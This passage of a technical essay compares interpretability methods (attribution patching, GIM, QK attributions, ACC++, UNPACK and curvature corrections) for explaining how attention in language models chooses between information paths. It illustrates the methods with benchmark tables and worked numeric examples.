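where m is the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, and "nothing" is a circuit without any connections. If f = 1, the circuit has the same preference as the whole model.

Two scores summarize f over circuits of different sizes. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average of f, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average distance between f and 1, and lower is better. The table compares GIM with edge attribution patching (EAP), which applies attribution patching to connections, and with EAP-IG, a version of EAP that averages slopes as integrated gradients does. The EAP-IG results are for the variant with the higher CPR.

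| Method | Average CPR | Average CMD |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

GIM clearly leads on CPR but only ties with EAP-IG on CMD, partly because the benchmark builds circuits differently for the two metrics. For CPR, it ranks connections by their signed scores, so connections that favour the wrong answer come last. For CMD, it ranks them by absolute score, so connections with a strong effect in either direction go in early. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at telling helpful connections from harmful ones, a distinction CMD ignores. They also object that CMD can penalize a method for correctly finding strong harmful connections, because including these lowers f.

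CPR also has a problem, because a circuit can score well on it without being a faithful copy of the model. An average of 2.13 means that the circuits prefer the right answer more than twice as strongly as the whole model does. They show which connections support the answer, but the average distance of their f from 1 must be at least 1.13, far above any value in the CMD column.

The benchmark results also don't show how much each of GIM's three changes contributed. Edin and colleagues examined this only for attributions to input tokens, which take less compute. The following figures are for Llama-3.2 1B answering yes/no questions and measure how far the output falls as the highest-scoring tokens are replaced, so higher is better.

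| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.69 |
| With the ordinary softmax slope | 0.68 |
| Without equal splitting | 0.45 |
| With the true slope of normalization | 0.36 |

Nearly all of the benefit here came from the normalization and product rules. The softmax change mattered more in some other models and tests, but its effect was generally smaller and less consistent than that of the other two rules. Freezing normalization alone was not reliable. On the same task, adding it to the plain gradient raised this model's score from 0.18 to 0.50 but lowered that of Qwen-2.5 3B from 0.57 to 0.43. It seems to help mainly when the method also corrects other errors, such as double counting.

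### What do these tests measure?

Measuring every intervention exactly does not always produce a better ranking than approximating the effects with an attribution method. In You and colleagues' cumulative tests on IMDB, the leave-one-out ranking had a gap of 3.14, less than half of CP-LRP's 6.75. Results on the circuit benchmark were similar. Edge activation patching reruns the model for each connection, so it measures the effect that EAP only estimates. On the indirect-object task, its CPR was slightly higher than GIM's in GPT-2 (2.30 against 2.24) but lower in Qwen-2.5 (1.21 against 2.02). On multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5, it scored 0.85 and GIM scored 2.47.

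These results make sense if components can replace one another. When two components can each replace the other, exact single removals give both low scores, so a ranking based on those scores may leave both out. A method that overestimates their separate effects may keep them. Methods that freeze gates may therefore succeed partly because they predict joint removals, even if they are less accurate about single ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because RelP also did well at predicting activation patching of one component at a time.

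These tests measure only how much a component affects the output. The component might supply information that a head copies or make the head read from a different position, but its measured effect is a single number either way. A method can therefore miss the second kind of influence and still do well, as long as it estimates the first kind well.

For example, suppose six components have true effects of 10, 6, 3, 1, 0 and 0, and the component with an effect of 3 acts only by changing attention weights. A method that holds these weights constant might estimate 10, 6, 0, 1, 0 and 0. These estimates have a correlation of 0.96 with the true effects, even though they miss the third-largest effect entirely. Another method might include effects through attention weights but have a lower correlation because its other estimates are noisy enough.

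The choice of inputs matters too. Arora and colleagues' sentence pairs differ mainly in whether a noun is singular or plural, as in "The parents" and "The parent". The model probably attends to much the same positions in both, so holding the attention weights constant would lose little. Their test also altered only MLP neurons, so the attention heads could still determine which positions the model read from. They report that RelP also did best among attribution methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where two of the tasks depend heavily on where the model attends. But the benchmark's circuit scores have the same limitation, because they measure a connection's total effect and not how that effect arises.

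### Is predicting interventions enough?

One can argue that predicting interventions is the right goal, and that also asking why a path was chosen adds nothing testable. Noninterference also defines dependence by changing an input and observing the result. Someone who wants to correct a model's behaviour needs to know which components to change, and a method that freezes gates can be good at finding them. Arora and colleagues used RelP to find a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that seemed to promote state capitals. When asked for the capital of the state containing a given city, the model usually named the capital, but changing this one neuron's activity made it name the state instead in most of their examples.

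This reply is convincing about the goal. A method that could predict the effects of every intervention, including changes to queries and to several components at once, would also predict when the model takes a different path. But existing benchmarks test only a small selection of interventions and mostly combine the different routes into one effect. They can show that a method that freezes gates is useful for finding important components without showing that it accounts for the choice between paths.

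To separate the two, one could make the same intervention twice, once with the attention weights held fixed and once with them free to change. The difference between the results is the part of the effect that depends on the weights changing. Suppose a name-mover head contributes +5 to the model's preference for "Alice" if it attends only to "Alice", and −5 if it attends only to "Bob". With weights of 0.9 on "Alice" and 0.1 on "Bob", it contributes 4. If an intervention on the head's query reverses the weights but leaves the values unchanged, the contribution becomes −4.

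| | True change | Predicted with weights frozen | Predicted from the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights held at original values | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weights free to change | −8 | 0 | −4.0 |

The frozen method predicts the effect exactly in the first row and misses it entirely in the second. The slope captures about half of the second effect, and would capture less if the head's attention were more concentrated. Ameisen and colleagues held attention weights constant when they tested their attribution graphs, as in the first row. Wang and colleagues replaced only the name movers' queries in their path-patching experiment, which corresponds to the second row.

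A benchmark could score methods on how well they predict the difference between the two rows over many pairs of inputs. Patching the whole query would be better than changing one attention score at a time, because it changes all of a head's scores together and a backup position is less likely to hide the effect. Some pairs should change only the values, because otherwise a method could do well by attributing every effect to the gates.

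## How can the conditional part be recovered, and at what price?

Rerunning the three-line program with a different input exposed its implicit flow, and activation patching does much the same for a network. The model recomputes every gate that comes after the patched value, so the change in the output includes the gate terms in full. Methods that need fewer runs have to approximate part of what a new run would compute.

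### Running the model again

A rerun is informative only if the new value makes the computation take a different path. In the three-line program, changing x from 7 to 8 reveals nothing. Control sentences can fail in the same way. Suppose a researcher studying what directs the name-mover heads in the sentence about Alice and Bob takes the control values from a sentence with "Carol" in place of "Alice". Bob is still the repeated name, in the same positions, so the name movers' queries should be almost the same in both sentences. Patching the queries would have hardly any effect, even though they determine which name the heads copy. A control sentence in which Alice is the repeated name would reveal the queries' role.

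The amount of computation grows with the number of places to test. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so patching each head once takes 144 runs for every pair of sentences. It also has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. Testing separately whether the earlier head in each pair affects the later head's queries, keys and values would take 28,512 interventions.

Even this might not be enough, because redundant parts can hide each other's effects. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes a model with two identical paths whose outputs combine like a logical OR. Either path alone produces the behaviour, so a search for a small circuit that reproduces it will keep one path and discard the other. Testing combinations of components would find both, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of components. The 26 heads of the indirect-object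 circuit form 325 pairs and about 67 million subsets.

Patching in the opposite direction reveals the effect of each path in an OR. The researcher starts from a control run in which both paths are off, and switching on either one produces the output. But this direction hides an AND, where neither path has any effect until the other is on. A researcher who doesn't know how the parts combine therefore has to patch in both directions, and even that can miss some effects when there are more than two parts.

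### Explaining an attention score

A rerun can show that a head's query matters without showing what in the query matters. Kamath and colleagues developed QK attributions to answer this. They train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, so that the vector at each position is approximately a sum of features. An attention score multiplies the vector at the reading position by the vector at the source position, so it expands into a sum over pairs of features:

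score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (u_i W v_jᵀ) + terms for biases and errors

Here a_i is the activity of feature i at the reading position and u_i is its vector. b_j and v_j are the same quantities for feature j at the source position, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term is how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score.

An attribution graph also has to show which heads matter for each edge. Kamath and colleagues calculate the share of the edge that passes through each head, which they call the head loading. Information can pass through several heads in turn between features many layers apart, and the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. They avoid this by placing features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer of attention. The disadvantage is that edges through the MLP layers lose the linearity they had with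 transcoders and may describe only the prompt in question.

The earlier graph for the prompt about Aunt Sally, which ends with a second "Aunt", showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku copied "Sally" but not why it attended to that word. QK attributions showed that the relevant heads attend to names in general, and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. An earlier group of heads contributes to this by attending from "Sally" back to the first "Aunt". They do so because features for first names at "Sally" match features for titles, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", at the first "Aunt".

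To test the explanation, Kamath and colleagues changed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" only where the selected heads computed their attention scores. Without these features, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads, and they suspect this was because later heads compensated for the change. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they got the same effect by intervening on fewer than half as many heads.

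A score can also have several independent causes. In a similar prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue", one contribution came from matching "Mary" with the token after an earlier "Mary", and another from matching features for the names of aunts and uncles. This is like two conditions joined by "or" in a program, except that the contributions add up.

### Choosing the right answer

For the question about the end of World War II, the heads that select option B respond to "correct answer" features on that option's tokens. Features at the reading position that indicate a multiple-choice question strengthen this response, although the heads have some tendency to attend to correct answers even without them. Kamath and colleagues tested this mechanism by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to option A or C, and report that the results supported it. They could not fully explain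 how the model recognized 1945 as correct, because error terms hid the inputs from other tokens.

The post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* argues that this can't be the only mechanism. If the options come before the question, the model can't compute which one is correct while processing them, because earlier positions cannot read later ones. The post tested Llama 3 models in three settings where accuracy was at least 90% with either order, and found that nearly the same heads contributed directly to the answer in both orders. It acknowledges that a list of heads gives an incomplete picture and that "correct answer" features could still help when the question comes first. Kamath and colleagues also studied a different model, so both findings may be right.

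Another example is closer to a branch. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". The two cases clearly differ in which heads carry the information from "banana". One group of heads attends to "banana" when the color fits, and another group does so when it doesn't. The features on "banana" that feed the two answers also differ somewhat, but not in a way that explains the answers. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of these heads, attention shifted between the groups and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

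The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. Neither case gave clear evidence that the model first computed the right answer and then compared it with the one in the prompt. The heads seem to test directly whether two things fit together. A graph with frozen attention would show only the active edge from "banana", not the comparison that selected it.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports preliminary work in which QK attributions also showed a negative interaction between features. This interaction can keep answer-selecting heads from attending to the correct option.

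### Why did the other positions lose?

QK attributions explain attention scores, but each attention weight also depends on how its score compares with the others. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the attributions for every position, including negative ones, but they have to search by hand for the important reasons why a head did *not* attend somewhere.

To see what this can miss, suppose a head gives token A a score of 10, token B a score of 5, and each of ten other tokens a score of 0.

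| | Score of B | Weight of A | Weight of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is in the text | 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| A is missing | 5 | none | 0.937 |

The head attends to A if A is in the text and otherwise to B. But B's score is the same in both cases, and so is the attribution of that score, so explaining B's score alone cannot show that B's weight depends on whether A is in the text.

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) note in *HeadVis* that they cannot yet detect this kind of priority rule, because they study one pair of positions at a time, and they don't know how often models use it. Their tool shows how an attention head behaves across a large body of text, which helps with a different weakness of single-prompt explanations. For example, none of the texts to which the answer-selecting head responded most strongly was a multiple-choice question. The head seems to have the more general role of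 finding content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat.

Even a correct attribution may not reveal the full condition. One attention head links the two tokens into which the model splits a year, such as "1" and "776". The attributions match a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits after it, which suggests that the head links the tokens of every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried one year after another in the same prompt, they found that the head attends strongly only for years up to 1986. Finding this boundary took many reruns, as it would for a program whose source code was not available.

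Reruns can also confirm an attribution. In a text about a trip to Zambia, another head attended strongly from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". The attributions pointed to a Zambia feature that an earlier head had written at the "a", and to a mismatch between the two countries. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Replacing it with other African countries gave a median weight of 0.27, so the mismatch matters but doesn't determine the weight by itself.

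### Replacing the attention layers

Attention heads are awkward units for a graph because one head can perform several unrelated functions. Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) replaces an attention layer with many smaller units, of which only a few are active at once. Each unit writes in a single direction, and groups of units share newly learned query and key matrices. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combined Lorsa units with transcoders in a two-layer model. It alternated between ordinary attribution and an analysis of feature pairs in the attention scores to produce a graph of how the model continues a repeated sequence. The model was too small to show more interesting behaviour.

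The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has since extended this to larger models. According to its software package *Llamascopium*, the team introduced "complete replacement models", which use both kinds of unit, in February 2026. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. Selecting a Lorsa unit displays the query and key features that contributed most to its attention, so the graph gives reasons why the unit read from a position as well as the information it carried.

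The drawback is that researchers have to train replacements for every layer, and the graph is only as good as those replacements. Luger and colleagues point out that because each unit writes in one direction, a simple operation such as copying any token is split among many units. Each unit's queries and keys can still be as complicated as those of an ordinary head.

### Tracing attention from a single run

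ACC++ needs neither replacement layers nor a second input. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, designed it to find what caused a head to attend from one token to another. It has four steps:

1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens.
2. Write the residual stream at one of the tokens as the sum of the outputs of all earlier components.
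3. Split each output into parts that lie along the directions the head uses to compare queries with keys. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
4. Estimate each signal's effect on the attention weight using integrated gradients. Remove the signals in order of this estimate, recomputing the weight each time, until it falls below a threshold.

The signals removed in step 4 count as the causes of the attention. The procedure then repeats for the heads that supplied them, working backwards through the model. For a head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 small, step 3 produces about 7,500 candidates for the query alone, so the last step is important.

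The previous version, ACC, replaced the softmax with a linear substitute, the amount by which the chosen score exceeded the average of the others. This can go wrong when only one rival matters. Suppose the chosen position has a score of 6, a rival has 5 and eight other positions have 0. Signal P lowers the rival's score by 4, and signal Q lowers one of the eight other scores by 4.

| | Change in the linear measure | Attention weight of the chosen position |
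|---|---|---|
| Original run | none | 0.72 |
| Without P | −0.44 | 0.05 |
| Without Q | −0.44 | 0.66 |

The linear measure gives P and Q equal importance, but only P keeps the head from attending to the rival. Evaluating the whole softmax distinguishes them, which addresses part of the gap that Kamath and colleagues describe. Removing signals cumulatively also helps with redundancy. If either of two signals is enough to keep the attention weight high, removing the first leaves the weight high, and the procedure continues until it has removed both.

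ACC++ produced much smaller graphs for the indirect-object task:

| Model | Nodes: ACC | Nodes: ACC++ | Edges: ACC | Edges: ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| GPT-2 Small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |

Removing the signals that ACC++ keeps is still enough to bring the attention weight below the threshold, and its smaller graphs overlap substantially with circuits that other researchers found by patching. Franco and colleagues also used a language model to describe the signals in words and tested whether each description distinguished the signal's strongest contexts from random ones. By this test, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models.

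The graphs also varied between prompts for supposedly the same task. GPT-2 used different circuits depending on the order of the names, while Pythia's circuits depended more on small changes in wording. A trace of one run may describe only one of several paths, as with a program. ACC++ also starts from attention that occurred, so it doesn't search for a head that would have mattered if it had attended somewhere else.

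Chen and colleagues take a different approach with UNPACK, the single-run method that assigned the S-inhibition heads' influence to the name movers' queries. UNPACK starts with each component's contribution to the score of the predicted token. It divides an attention head's contribution among source positions, and an MLP's among neurons. It then divides each share among the earlier components that helped select that position or neuron, and repeats this until all the credit has reached the input tokens. One version follows only the keys of an attention head, and another splits the credit equally among the query, key and value routes.

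On GPT-2 small, UNPACK recovered all three connections between heads that Wang and colleagues described, including whether each ran through queries, keys or values. It gave the most credit to the correct name in 97% of prompts. Copying alone could produce that result, so Chen and colleagues also compared the two mentions of the repeated name. The first mention kept strong credit for promoting itself, while the second lost it. This difference did not appear in control sentences with three different names.

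These credits are less directly testable than the signals in ACC++. The equal division into thirds is a convention, and after the first step the method divides a head's credit among positions by their attention weights alone. It also needs a correction when contributions cancel. If two components contribute +5 and −4.9 to a score, dividing by their sum, 0.1, would give them 50 and −49 times the available credit. UNPACK limits how small the divisor can become, which prevents such large credits but means they no longer add up exactly. At the first step, inactive neurons receive no credit, so a neuron that mattered because it was inactive is missing here too.

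### Adding curvature to the slope

Attribution patching can keep its gates and improve its estimate by including curvature, which is how fast the slope itself changes. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use the next term of the Taylor series. If M is the model's output score as a function of an internal value a, and patching changes a by δ, then

M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

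where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The first term is ordinary attribution patching. The second captures what happens when two factors change together, such as a gate and its signal. In the earlier example of one input that feeds both a query and a key, the slope predicted a fall of 360 instead of 180. The curvature term adds back 180, which makes the prediction exact.

This method is less reliable when a gate saturates. The table shows the effect of switching off the earlier sigmoid conditional, 3 · σ(s), from three starting points. The last column shows the result of dividing the change into five steps and recalculating the slope and curvature at the start of each.

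| Change in s | True change in output | Slope only | Slope and curvature | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to −6 | −2.63 | −2.52 | −10.20 | −2.72 |
| 4.6 to −4.6 | −2.94 | −0.27 | −1.50 | −2.97 |
| 10 to −10 | −3.00 | −0.003 | −0.03 | −2.58 |

In the first row, the slope happens to give a good estimate, and adding the curvature term ruins it because the curve bends back before the change is complete. In the last row, the curve is so flat at the starting point that neither term contains much information about the switch. Taking several steps works in all three cases because some of the steps fall where the gate is closing.

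Zhang and Wang found the same pattern in language models. They measured the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Slope only | Slope and curvature | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
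| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction works very well on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 and Llama, but hardly helps with factual recall. In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error. Integrated gradients gave a similar error for GPT-2 (3.3%) with the same amount of computation as five steps, so the correction has only a small advantage over averaging slopes.

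GIM, which did well on circuit scores in the previous section, had an error of 54.7% in the GPT-2 test and was significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. This fits the suspicion that GIM is better at predicting the effect of removing many connections together than the effect of changing single components.

The study's main contribution may be its finding that most of the error in attribution patching comes from how later parts of the network, including later gates, respond to the change. The curvature of the whole network was between 2 and 66 times as large as the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function, and the two had almost no correlation. A correction based only on the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%.

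For example, attribution patching ranked one early head in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit 27th, although its true effect was the seventh largest. This head influences the answer through later heads, so a slope is likely to underestimate its effect. The curvature term moved it up to 12th, but this correction only improves the estimate of the total effect. It does not show how much of that effect ran through attention weights.

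Zhang and Wang propose treating a large curvature term, relative to the slope estimate, as a warning that the estimate may be inaccurate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 for this ratio caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components were that inaccurate. They report that correcting only the flagged components in GPT-2 achieved 97% of the improvement from correcting every component, with 28% of the computation.

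The compute savings are unclear. Calculating the warning sign already requires the curvature term, and once that is available the one-step correction needs no further work. Zhang and Wang's correction also takes one forward and two backward passes for each head, while patching the head takes one forward pass and gives the exact effect. On large models, the correction takes far less compute than integrated gradients, with 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task against about 25 GPU-days. But for a short list of doubtful heads, patching seems the better choice.

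### Which influences should count?

Tracking every control dependence in a program often marks nearly everything, and including every gate influence in a network has a similar result. Every attention score affects all the weights at its reading position, and each score contains a term for every pair of active features. With 200 active features per token, one score has 40,000 terms. A model with 144 heads computes 727,200 scores on a text of 100 tokens, and together these contain about 29 billion terms. Nearly all of the terms are too small to matter, but few are exactly zero.

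Each method therefore needs a rule for choosing among them, much as strict control dependence, *DTA++* and Conflux choose which branches should pass on a mark.

| Method | What it requires | Which influences it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | One run per intervention | Those with a large effect for the chosen pair of inputs |
| QK attributions | Trained features | The largest terms in a score |
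| ACC++ | One run of the model | Signals whose removal brings an attention weight below a threshold |
| UNPACK | One run of the model | Paths with more than a minimum amount of credit |
| Curvature correction | Three passes per head | All, with a warning for doubtful estimates |

Reducing the edges in Gemma-2 2B from 7,086 to 215 resembles going from following all branches to following selected ones. Both times, a better rule removed many connections without losing the ones that researchers recognized as important. But Hough and Bell could write down the correct marks for their encoding tasks in advance, while nobody has a complete list of the correct influences in a language model. The reference circuits came from other imperfect methods.

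Another option is to change the model so that there are fewer influences to choose from, much as Tiwari and colleagues designed a processor without conditional jumps. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse. In ten attribution graphs, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the total attribution. This makes tracing easier, but the explanation applies to the retrained model and not necessarily to the original.

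The parallel with taint tracking fails because influences in a network have sizes and signs. A taint mark is either present or absent, and one correct rule can determine whether it should propagate. In a network, a hundred influences of 0.01 in the same direction matter as much as one influence of 1, yet a threshold of 0.05 would discard them all. Two large influences may also cancel, so keeping only one gives a less accurate account than omitting both. What counts as over-tainting in a network therefore depends partly on how much detail a researcher wants, and no threshold is right for every purpose.

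Program analysis can also be guaranteed to miss nothing, if people accept false alarms. Denning and Denning's compiler check covers every assignment that a branch might control. None of the methods for networks offers a comparable guarantee. Activation patching is exact for the interventions that someone tries, but gives no definite result for the rest. Zhang and Wang state that their correction doesn't address whether a circuit is complete.

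*Information Flow in Computational Systems* (Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover, 2020) defines the flow of information about a chosen message through a network of communicating parts, mainly with neuroscience in mind. In theory, this definition guarantees an unbroken path from the input to any output that depends on the message. Checking each connection separately would not guarantee this, because one connection might carry a random bit and another the same bit, flipped whenever the message is 1. Neither reveals anything about the message on its own, but together they determine it. The definition therefore considers what a connection reveals when combined with others. Applying it to a language model would mean estimating such combinations over many inputs, and their number grows exponentially, the same problem that makes exhaustive patching impractical.
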